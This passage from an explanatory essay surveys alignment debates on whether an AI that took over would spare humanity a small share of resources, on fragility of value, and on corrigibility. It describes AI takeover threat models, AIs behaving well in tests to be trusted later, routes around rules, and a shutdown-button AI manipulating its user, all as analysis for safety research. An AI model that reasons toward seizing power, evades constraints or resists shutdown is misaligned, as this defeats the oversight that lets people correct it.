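| Value the AI gets from its own ends | Value it gets from people | People's share, budget of 1 | People's share, budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
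| Proportional | Proportional | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional | Square root | 0.0026% | 0.000026% |
| Proportional | Logarithm | 1.0% | 0.010% |
| Square root | Square root | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| Logarithm | Logarithm | 1% | 1% |

Every row is additively separable, so separability alone doesn't give people anything. In this model, the AI's concern for people also needs diminishing returns.

The last column is relevant to a disagreement in the comments on Greenblatt's essay. If the AI values resources for its own ends in proportion to their amount, people get a fixed amount and everything the AI gains beyond that goes to its own ends. The commenter with the peaches objected that even if saving Earth takes only a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, that billionth may be a whole galaxy, and an AI with only a slight preference for saving Earth might not give up a galaxy to do it. Greenblatt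 answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent would still spend a billionth of its resources after learning that it was extremely rich. The last two rows of the table describe this kind of caring.

Christiano measures how kind an agent is mainly by the share of its resources that it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. By that definition, an AI with a kindness of one millionth spends a millionth of its budget on them. But the difference between a budget share and a coefficient matters as much here as it did for weight errors. Training might give an AI only a small coefficient on people's welfare, and if that term is proportional to the resources spent on people, the AI would spend nothing on them.

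Christiano mentions that an AI could also behave as if it contained many smaller agents, each with its own share of the budget. The kind agents would then spend their share on people even if none of the agents had diminishing returns. The commenter accepted that groups of agents can work this way, and that people sometimes do, but thought it a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

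How much weight the AI must give people for them to get a billionth of the resources therefore varies a great deal. If both terms are logarithms, a weight of a billionth is enough. If the value of the AI's own ends is proportional to resources and its concern for people grows with the square root of what they get, the weight must be about 1 in 16,000, with a budget of one unit. If both terms are proportional, the weight must be at least half.

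### What the share is worth to people

People could survive on a tiny share of resources and still lose almost everything. On the linear views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the value of the future is proportional to the resources that go to good things, so leaving people a billionth of all resources is as bad as losing 99.9999999% of them. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to have long and happy lives might consider the same outcome quite good.

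*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs might leave humanity a tiny share because they slightly endorse its welfare, and says people could still win a larger share while AIs lack an overwhelming advantage. Both sides largely agree that surviving with so little would be a great loss. Greenblatt writes that an AI takeover would probably make the future much less good even if humanity survived. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life.

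The small-share argument therefore counts more against the claim that an AI takeover would kill everyone than against the fragility thesis. To a person with linear values, a future in which people get only a small share is almost worthless compared with what it could have been.

### Concerns that can run out

Concern for people might also have a natural limit, because there are only about eight billion of them to save. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's copy of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it lets people use as they like, and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself. This AI would never give people a star, but it would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, as much as it could gain from eight million stars, so it would give up some of its growth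 to avoid killing them.

Whether that is enough depends on how much the AI must give up to spare people. If it had to give up a galaxy, which has about a hundred billion stars, this AI would kill them. To spare them, it would have to value each life at more than 12 stars. The example shows how an AI might spare people without giving them anything more, but the AI in it cares too little to spare them if it must give up as much as the other commenter supposed.

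In *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably want all the resources it can get, because one preference that it can't fully satisfy is enough. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but the wish to make the world better is not, so someone with both always has a use for more resources. Even a goal as simple as painting a car red might have this effect, because the AI could keep using resources to make sure that the car was red and that nobody ever repainted it.

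This is a good argument that such an AI won't stop at one solar system, but it doesn't follow that people get nothing. Someone who wants to improve the world without limit still meets urgent needs, such as breathing, first. Likewise, the AI spends on its unlimited preference only what remains after it has met its more urgent needs. If the first resources spent on people are worth more to the AI than any other use of them, providing for people is one of those needs.

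Carlsmith adds that an AI might have no preference that needs a great many resources, and that even if it has one, it matters how much utility is at stake. Suppose an AI can get 99% of its available utility from a very small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. In the square-root example, changing the AI's own ends in this way raises people's share from 0.0026% to about 26%. The weight on people is still 0.01, but the AI's other use of the resources is worth a hundredth as much to it.

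Such an AI also has less reason to seize power. If it could get its 99% by cooperating and would get nothing after a failed takeover, it should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and expects a thousandth of them from cooperating, should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 0.1%.

This protection weakens as AI becomes more powerful. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers giving AIs what they want when doing so takes little, for example by positively reinforcing an AI's behaviour if it wants that. It warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, gaining the last 1% of what it wants is enough reason to try.

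### Too many things to care about

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies to people who think that Earth is safe because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave that much for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. He expects Arnault to refuse, though Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

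Christiano could accept all of this, because he thinks the AI may well want to spare people. But Yudkowsky also remarks that if Arnault kept spending $77 on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and many more than three billion are possible. An AI could care faintly about people and still neglect them because it cares similarly about too many other things. Even with logarithmic utility, an AI that cared equally about more than 2.2 billion things would give each of them less than Earth's share of the sunlight.

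Another commenter on Greenblatt's essay described a related problem. The AI might put each block of resources to the use it values most, and helping people could be something it values every time but never its first choice.

One possible answer is that people are everywhere in an AI's training data, unlike a random thing it might care about. That is a good reason to expect an AI to have some preference about people, but a weaker reason to expect one they would welcome.

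### Preferences that interfere with one another

The model assumes that resources spent on people add only to the term for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. In their view, an AI with partly human values differs from an AI that has fully human values at a low weight and would act on them once its other preferences were satisfied.

For the sake of argument, they imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference. They still expect a bad result, because the preferences are "not all independent" and distort each other. Just as people might remove deadly mosquitoes from the nature they preserve, an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably change them too.

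On this view, the AI's own values are not additively separable. Its total value may still be a sum of many preferences, but not of one term for people and another for everything else, because several preferences apply to the same people.

Suppose an AI gives its concern for people a weight of one millionth and its liking for calm minds a weight of two millionths. Leaving people as they are fully satisfies the concern and doesn't satisfy the liking at all, for a total of 1 millionth. Editing them to be a little calmer satisfies 90% of the concern and 10% of the liking, for a total of 1.1 millionths, so the AI edits them. Diminishing returns to resources don't prevent this, because they affect how many resources the AI devotes to people, not which version of people it prefers.

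Christiano's own reasoning strengthens the objection. If sparing people takes so few resources that tiny preferences decide what happens to them, tiny preferences for changing them matter too. Christiano allowed for this when he wrote that an AI might slightly want people to survive or slightly want them to die.

Greenblatt also considers motives to kill people, or to change them so much against their will that he counts it as death. He gives these motives an 8% chance of causing many deaths. He thinks they are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up with something less specific than a preference about the people now alive. But a wish to protect them is just as specific, so reflection might remove it too. Soares expects an AI that cares a little about "something kinda like humans" might build an improved imitation of them instead.

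The outcome also depends on what the AI takes its concern for people to mean. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, one that holds people to the values of the 2020s forever, and one that counts all animals almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In each, a small concern for people contains the kinds of error described by the fragility thesis for a full set of values.

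Christiano answers that ordinary kindness is much simpler than this. Someone trying to help other creatures who finds that they hate the help will try something else. This requires attention to what the creatures object to, but not a complete account of what they value. It is his strongest point, because an AI could respect people's choices without having learned to value novelty or knowledge itself.

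Soares replied that people might agree to each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they could permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy. Another participant asked why the AI wouldn't then leave people alone. That would avoid many of these mistakes, but an AI using the Sun's energy would have to let some sunlight reach Earth, so even leaving people alone would require it to care about what happened to them.

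The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He also said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but change them, rather than kill them.

### How likely such a concern is

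Human behaviour is the main evidence that an intelligent mind can care a little about weaker ones, but it supports both sides. Although people spend money on protecting chimpanzees, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both species of chimpanzee are endangered anyway, because people also want land and wood. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing very small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to what else they are doing, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

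Greenblatt first guessed an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that in about 20% of those cases the motive would be too weak or fail for some other reason. That left about a 70% chance that a small motive would exist and be enough. But the 85% included AIs that would spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. The reader with the example of the stars gave only about a 1% chance that training would produce a concern for people. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

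None of these probabilities comes from an experiment. Christiano and Greenblatt make a good case that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, so it wouldn't need to care much about them to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that caring a little doesn't guarantee people either a share of the resources or a life they would want. But they show only that such a concern could go wrong, not that nearly all such concerns would.

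Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to language models' choices, and the logarithm is the form most favourable to Christiano. But they chose that form themselves, and the models were comparing sentences, not dividing resources. A more relevant experiment would have a model divide a budget between its assigned task and the interests of people the task affects, then repeat this with a budget 100 times larger. If the model gave those people the same share, its concern would resemble the kind Greenblatt describes. If it gave them the same amount, their share would shrink towards nothing as its resources grew.

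## Whether the error matters if the AI does not maximise

The fragility thesis and the hope that people might keep a small share both concern an AI that already controls the future. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether developers have to build an AI whose values would be tested by that much control. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI optimising very hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right would create a world roughly worthless to people. He also expects current training methods to fall short of "exactly right". But he thinks an AI can be safe even if nobody would want its goals optimised that hard.

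Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to optimise the galaxies without ever accepting correction. Carlsmith's alternative is an AI that follows instructions safely, which means it doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its values, and doesn't try to take control. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts being shut down or having its values changed.

A sovereign AI with perfect values would still take over the world, because control would help it do good. So giving an AI the right values is different from keeping it under human control. Carlsmith thinks getting the values right may be notably harder, and doubts that a perfectly benevolent dictator would clearly be ideal anyway.

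Yudkowsky now relies less on the fragility thesis. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that he and Soares don't press it very hard in their book, because he doesn't expect current methods to come that close to human values.

### Refusing an action

Carlsmith wants AIs to reject certain actions because of what the actions are. For example, someone with a rule against lying won't lie, even if telling the truth now will lead them to tell five lies later. Someone who wanted to minimise their total number of lies would tell the one lie to avoid the five.

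He compares this kind of refusal to recognising cats. Adversarial examples show that an image classifier can be odd by human standards, but it can still be reliable enough on photographs unlike those in its training. Choosing an option that fits someone's instructions is like choosing a picture of a cat from a set of pictures. Neither task requires the AI to search for the most extreme example, such as the most cat-like image possible, which is where a slightly wrong concept does the most damage.

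Suppose that one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, provided the two concepts agree in the situations where seizing power is possible. Two honest people also disagree about what honesty requires in some strange hypothetical cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them will lie whenever something unusual happens. Carlsmith accepts that the difference still makes the second AI harder to predict.

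Even when the most honest action available differs from the most schmonest one, the result may not be dangerous, because neither action need involve taking over the world. An AI that wants some outcome in the distant future has a reason to gain power, whatever the outcome is, but an AI that wants its next action to have a certain property usually doesn't.

This argument therefore doesn't depend on how the dimensions of value combine. An AI might leave novelty out of its values, or treat joy and knowledge as substitutes when they are complements, but the losses calculated for those errors are losses in the future the AI would choose. If it refuses to take that choice away from people, that future never comes about. Its errors can still spoil particular tasks, and the people who give the instructions may have values that ruin the future for one another.

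### What can get around a refusal

Carlsmith concedes that some AIs will have to pursue results over months or years, because people will want them to. He hopes they will do so only when instructed, as a virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it. But an AI pursuing a distant goal has a reason to look for ways around whatever restrains it.

Researchers call one form of this problem the nearest unblocked strategy. If developers train an AI not to lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Adding more prohibitions helps only if they cover nearly every route. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to an AI that followed human moral rules perfectly, because it could look for a takeover that broke none of them. The objection is strongest for an AI so powerful that it has a great many routes. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs with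 intermediate abilities, which would have fewer.

The comparison with cats is also weaker if the AI is looking for a way around a rule. Nobody designs photographs of cats to fool the classifier, but an AI with a distant goal would search for actions that its concept of honesty wrongly allows. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that small errors in a concept are bad if the concept has to restrain some other optimisation.

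He also worries about how much weight a refusal should have. This again raises the question of how values combine, this time for the AI's motives. If an AI puts a weight of 100 on not lying and adds up its reasons, it will turn down a lie that would gain it 50 and tell one that would gain it 200. If honesty is instead essential, so that no gain could make up for a lie, the AI will refuse both. But almost any statement has some tiny chance of counting as a lie, so the AI might care about little except reducing that chance. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that developers will have to find a weight that is neither too low nor too high. With any finite weight, however, a large enough gain would outweigh the AI's refusal, and the gains from seizing power could be enormous.

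An AI's refusals may also fail to carry over to its successor. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard* pointed out that an AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same objection. Carlsmith replies to this kind of worry that a safe AI should also refuse to build an unsafe successor. That is right, but training then has to teach this refusal too.

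Carlsmith thinks the step from safe situations to dangerous ones could also be quite hard. Developers can check an AI's behaviour while it has no real chance of seizing power, but they need it to behave well when it has one. An AI might behave well during tests just so that it will be trusted later, which has no equivalent in image recognition. Even if the AI isn't pretending, greater opportunities could tempt it more, or show that its refusals were shallow.

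Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks the difference could be much smaller. Developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. The argument that AIs have strange motives shows only that they will behave oddly on some inputs, not that they will do so on the inputs that matter or that the odd behaviour will be an attempt to gain power.

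He takes some comfort from how well existing models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The experiments on o3 make that less reassuring, since a model that is honest only to score well with its grader could behave just as well.

### Whether a powerful AI would accept correction

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that a corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than a sovereign, but they expect attempts to build a corrigible AI with current methods to fail. Powerful AIs would then end up in charge even if nobody intended it, and it would still matter how good the future they most prefer is. Yudkowsky and Soares give their main reasons in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reproduces parts of the online supplement to their book. They argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI's safeguards are obstacles to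 whatever it is trying to do. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" for a very intelligent system.

They use a shutdown button to illustrate the difficulty. An AI is supposed to maximise U₁, which rewards following instructions, until someone presses the button, and then to maximise U₂, which rewards shutting down cleanly. While it is maximising U₁, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because pressing it would lead to less U₁.

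An obvious repair, a single function V equal to U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does, can still give the AI a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the AI expects to score 10 by carrying on and 5 by shutting down. It prefers that nobody press the button. Doubling U₂ makes both scores 10, so the AI no longer cares. But if its work suffers a setback and it expects only 6 from carrying on, it would rather shut down, and it might frighten its user into pressing the button. Any fixed scaling fails as soon as the AI's prospects change. Yudkowsky and Soares report that workshops with strong mathematicians produced no really good solution, though they add that the world has put little effort into the problem.

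Carlsmith thinks this line of research has focused too much on agents that maximise one consistent utility function over time. An AI that refuses to interfere with the button because of what interfering is, without weighing the consequences, doesn't fit that model. This is a good answer to the puzzle about V, but it doesn't show that training can produce such an AI, or that its refusals would survive once it became much more capable.

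He also asks for an argument, which nobody has given in detail, for a "fragility of corrigibility" to match the fragility of value. It would have to show that if one set of decision rules keeps an advanced AI safe in new situations, a slightly different set that produces identical behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will instil "brittle proxies" for corrigibility, which go badly wrong as the AI becomes more capable, but their reasons are quite general and don't show how small an error would be enough.

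In the most detailed reader reply to Carlsmith's essay, the reader argues that people keep to moral rules partly because they care what kind of person they are and feel rewarded for thinking well of themselves, whereas developers mostly reward AIs for results. The AI's main planning would then aim at results, with the rules as an outer constraint that a sufficiently clever planner would get around. The reader would prefer to give the AI the goal of keeping a particular person in control, so that its planning would also serve safety. That would remove the conflict, but it would also make safety depend on an outcome the AI pursues, and slightly wrong values do the most harm when they shape such outcomes.

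Another reader noted that Carlsmith's essay leaves out the "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if careful developers build only AIs that accept correction, someone else may build one that doesn't. Carlsmith does touch on this worry in a footnote. He doubts that attackers would have such a decisive advantage that the only safe outcomes are a benevolent AI ruler or an enforced limit on AI development, and he would ask safe superintelligences for help with the problem.

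### Correcting errors over time

If people can keep correcting an AI, its values don't have to be right at the start. Christiano argues that an AI that only roughly shares its overseers' preferences will still know that they want the match to improve, and will help them improve it. Small errors would then shrink with each round of correction. He uses the term "basin of attraction" for the neighbourhood of preferences from which AIs would move towards the right ones.

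*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025, disputes this with a comparison to shipbuilding. In its example, engineers can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They soon fix the leaks and drag that show up on the lake. Once the tests stop finding faults, the ship's safety depends on how well the engineers understand storms, rust and collisions.

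An AI that has helped with ten large research projects, and has improved itself along the way, is in a similar position to the ship in the storm. It may have thought hard about its habits and found that it doesn't endorse some of them. Until then, the AI and its developers may not know about the conflict, in which case even a perfectly honest AI couldn't report it. The author argues that machine learning makes this worse, because training against a bad behaviour removes the behaviour without showing whether its cause has gone.

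A commenter asked why there would be no middle stage in which the AI notices the change and warns its developers. The author agreed that there could be one, but thought such changes usually happen quickly. Another commenter objected that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. If an AI's values changed that slowly, developers would have a chance to notice. The author's estimate that correction is almost certain to fail is a considered opinion, based on listing possible hidden flaws and judging how likely each one is.

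### How hard an agent has to optimise

Carlsmith's concession covers only extreme optimisation, so it matters how much optimisation it takes for similar values to lead to very different outcomes. Very different values do so with hardly any. Someone who wants paperclips will produce little that other people care about, even if they work half-heartedly. For similar values, the amount depends on what kind of error the learned values contain.

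Suppose an AI looks at some random options and takes the one with the highest score. The true value of each option comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a variant, one option in 10,000 also gets a bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points that raises its score but not its true value. The table gives the average true value of the AI's choice. I calculated these figures from the model; they are not published results.

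| Options searched | Ordinary errors only | With rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | about 0 |

Searching more options always helps when errors are ordinary, but only at first when they are rare and large. In that case, after 100,000 options the AI's choice is no better than a random one, even though the learned values are the same in every row of that column. An AI that stopped after 1,000 options would do well, but it could not tell from its scores when to stop, because they keep rising as the true value falls.

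### Many agents with different errors

Most discussions of fragility imagine a single agent that nobody else can check. Carlsmith notes that many people expect a balance of power to soften the problem, but he hasn't yet seen a strong account of why it would.

Different errors can compensate for one another under some conditions. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for joy, 0.3 for knowledge and 0.2 for novelty, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and three AIs each control a third of the resources. Each AI leaves out a different dimension and divides its share between the other two in their true proportions. Any one of them alone would produce a future worth nothing. Together they spend about 45% of the resources on joy, 32% on knowledge and 23% on novelty, and achieve 99.4% of the best possible value.

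Dividing power among the three AIs helps only if value depends on the totals across the whole future. If joy, knowledge and novelty have to occur in the same lives to be worth anything, the future is still worth nothing, because no AI produces all three. The AIs must also make different mistakes, since dividing power would not help if all three left out novelty. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models have more similar preferences, which makes different mistakes less likely.
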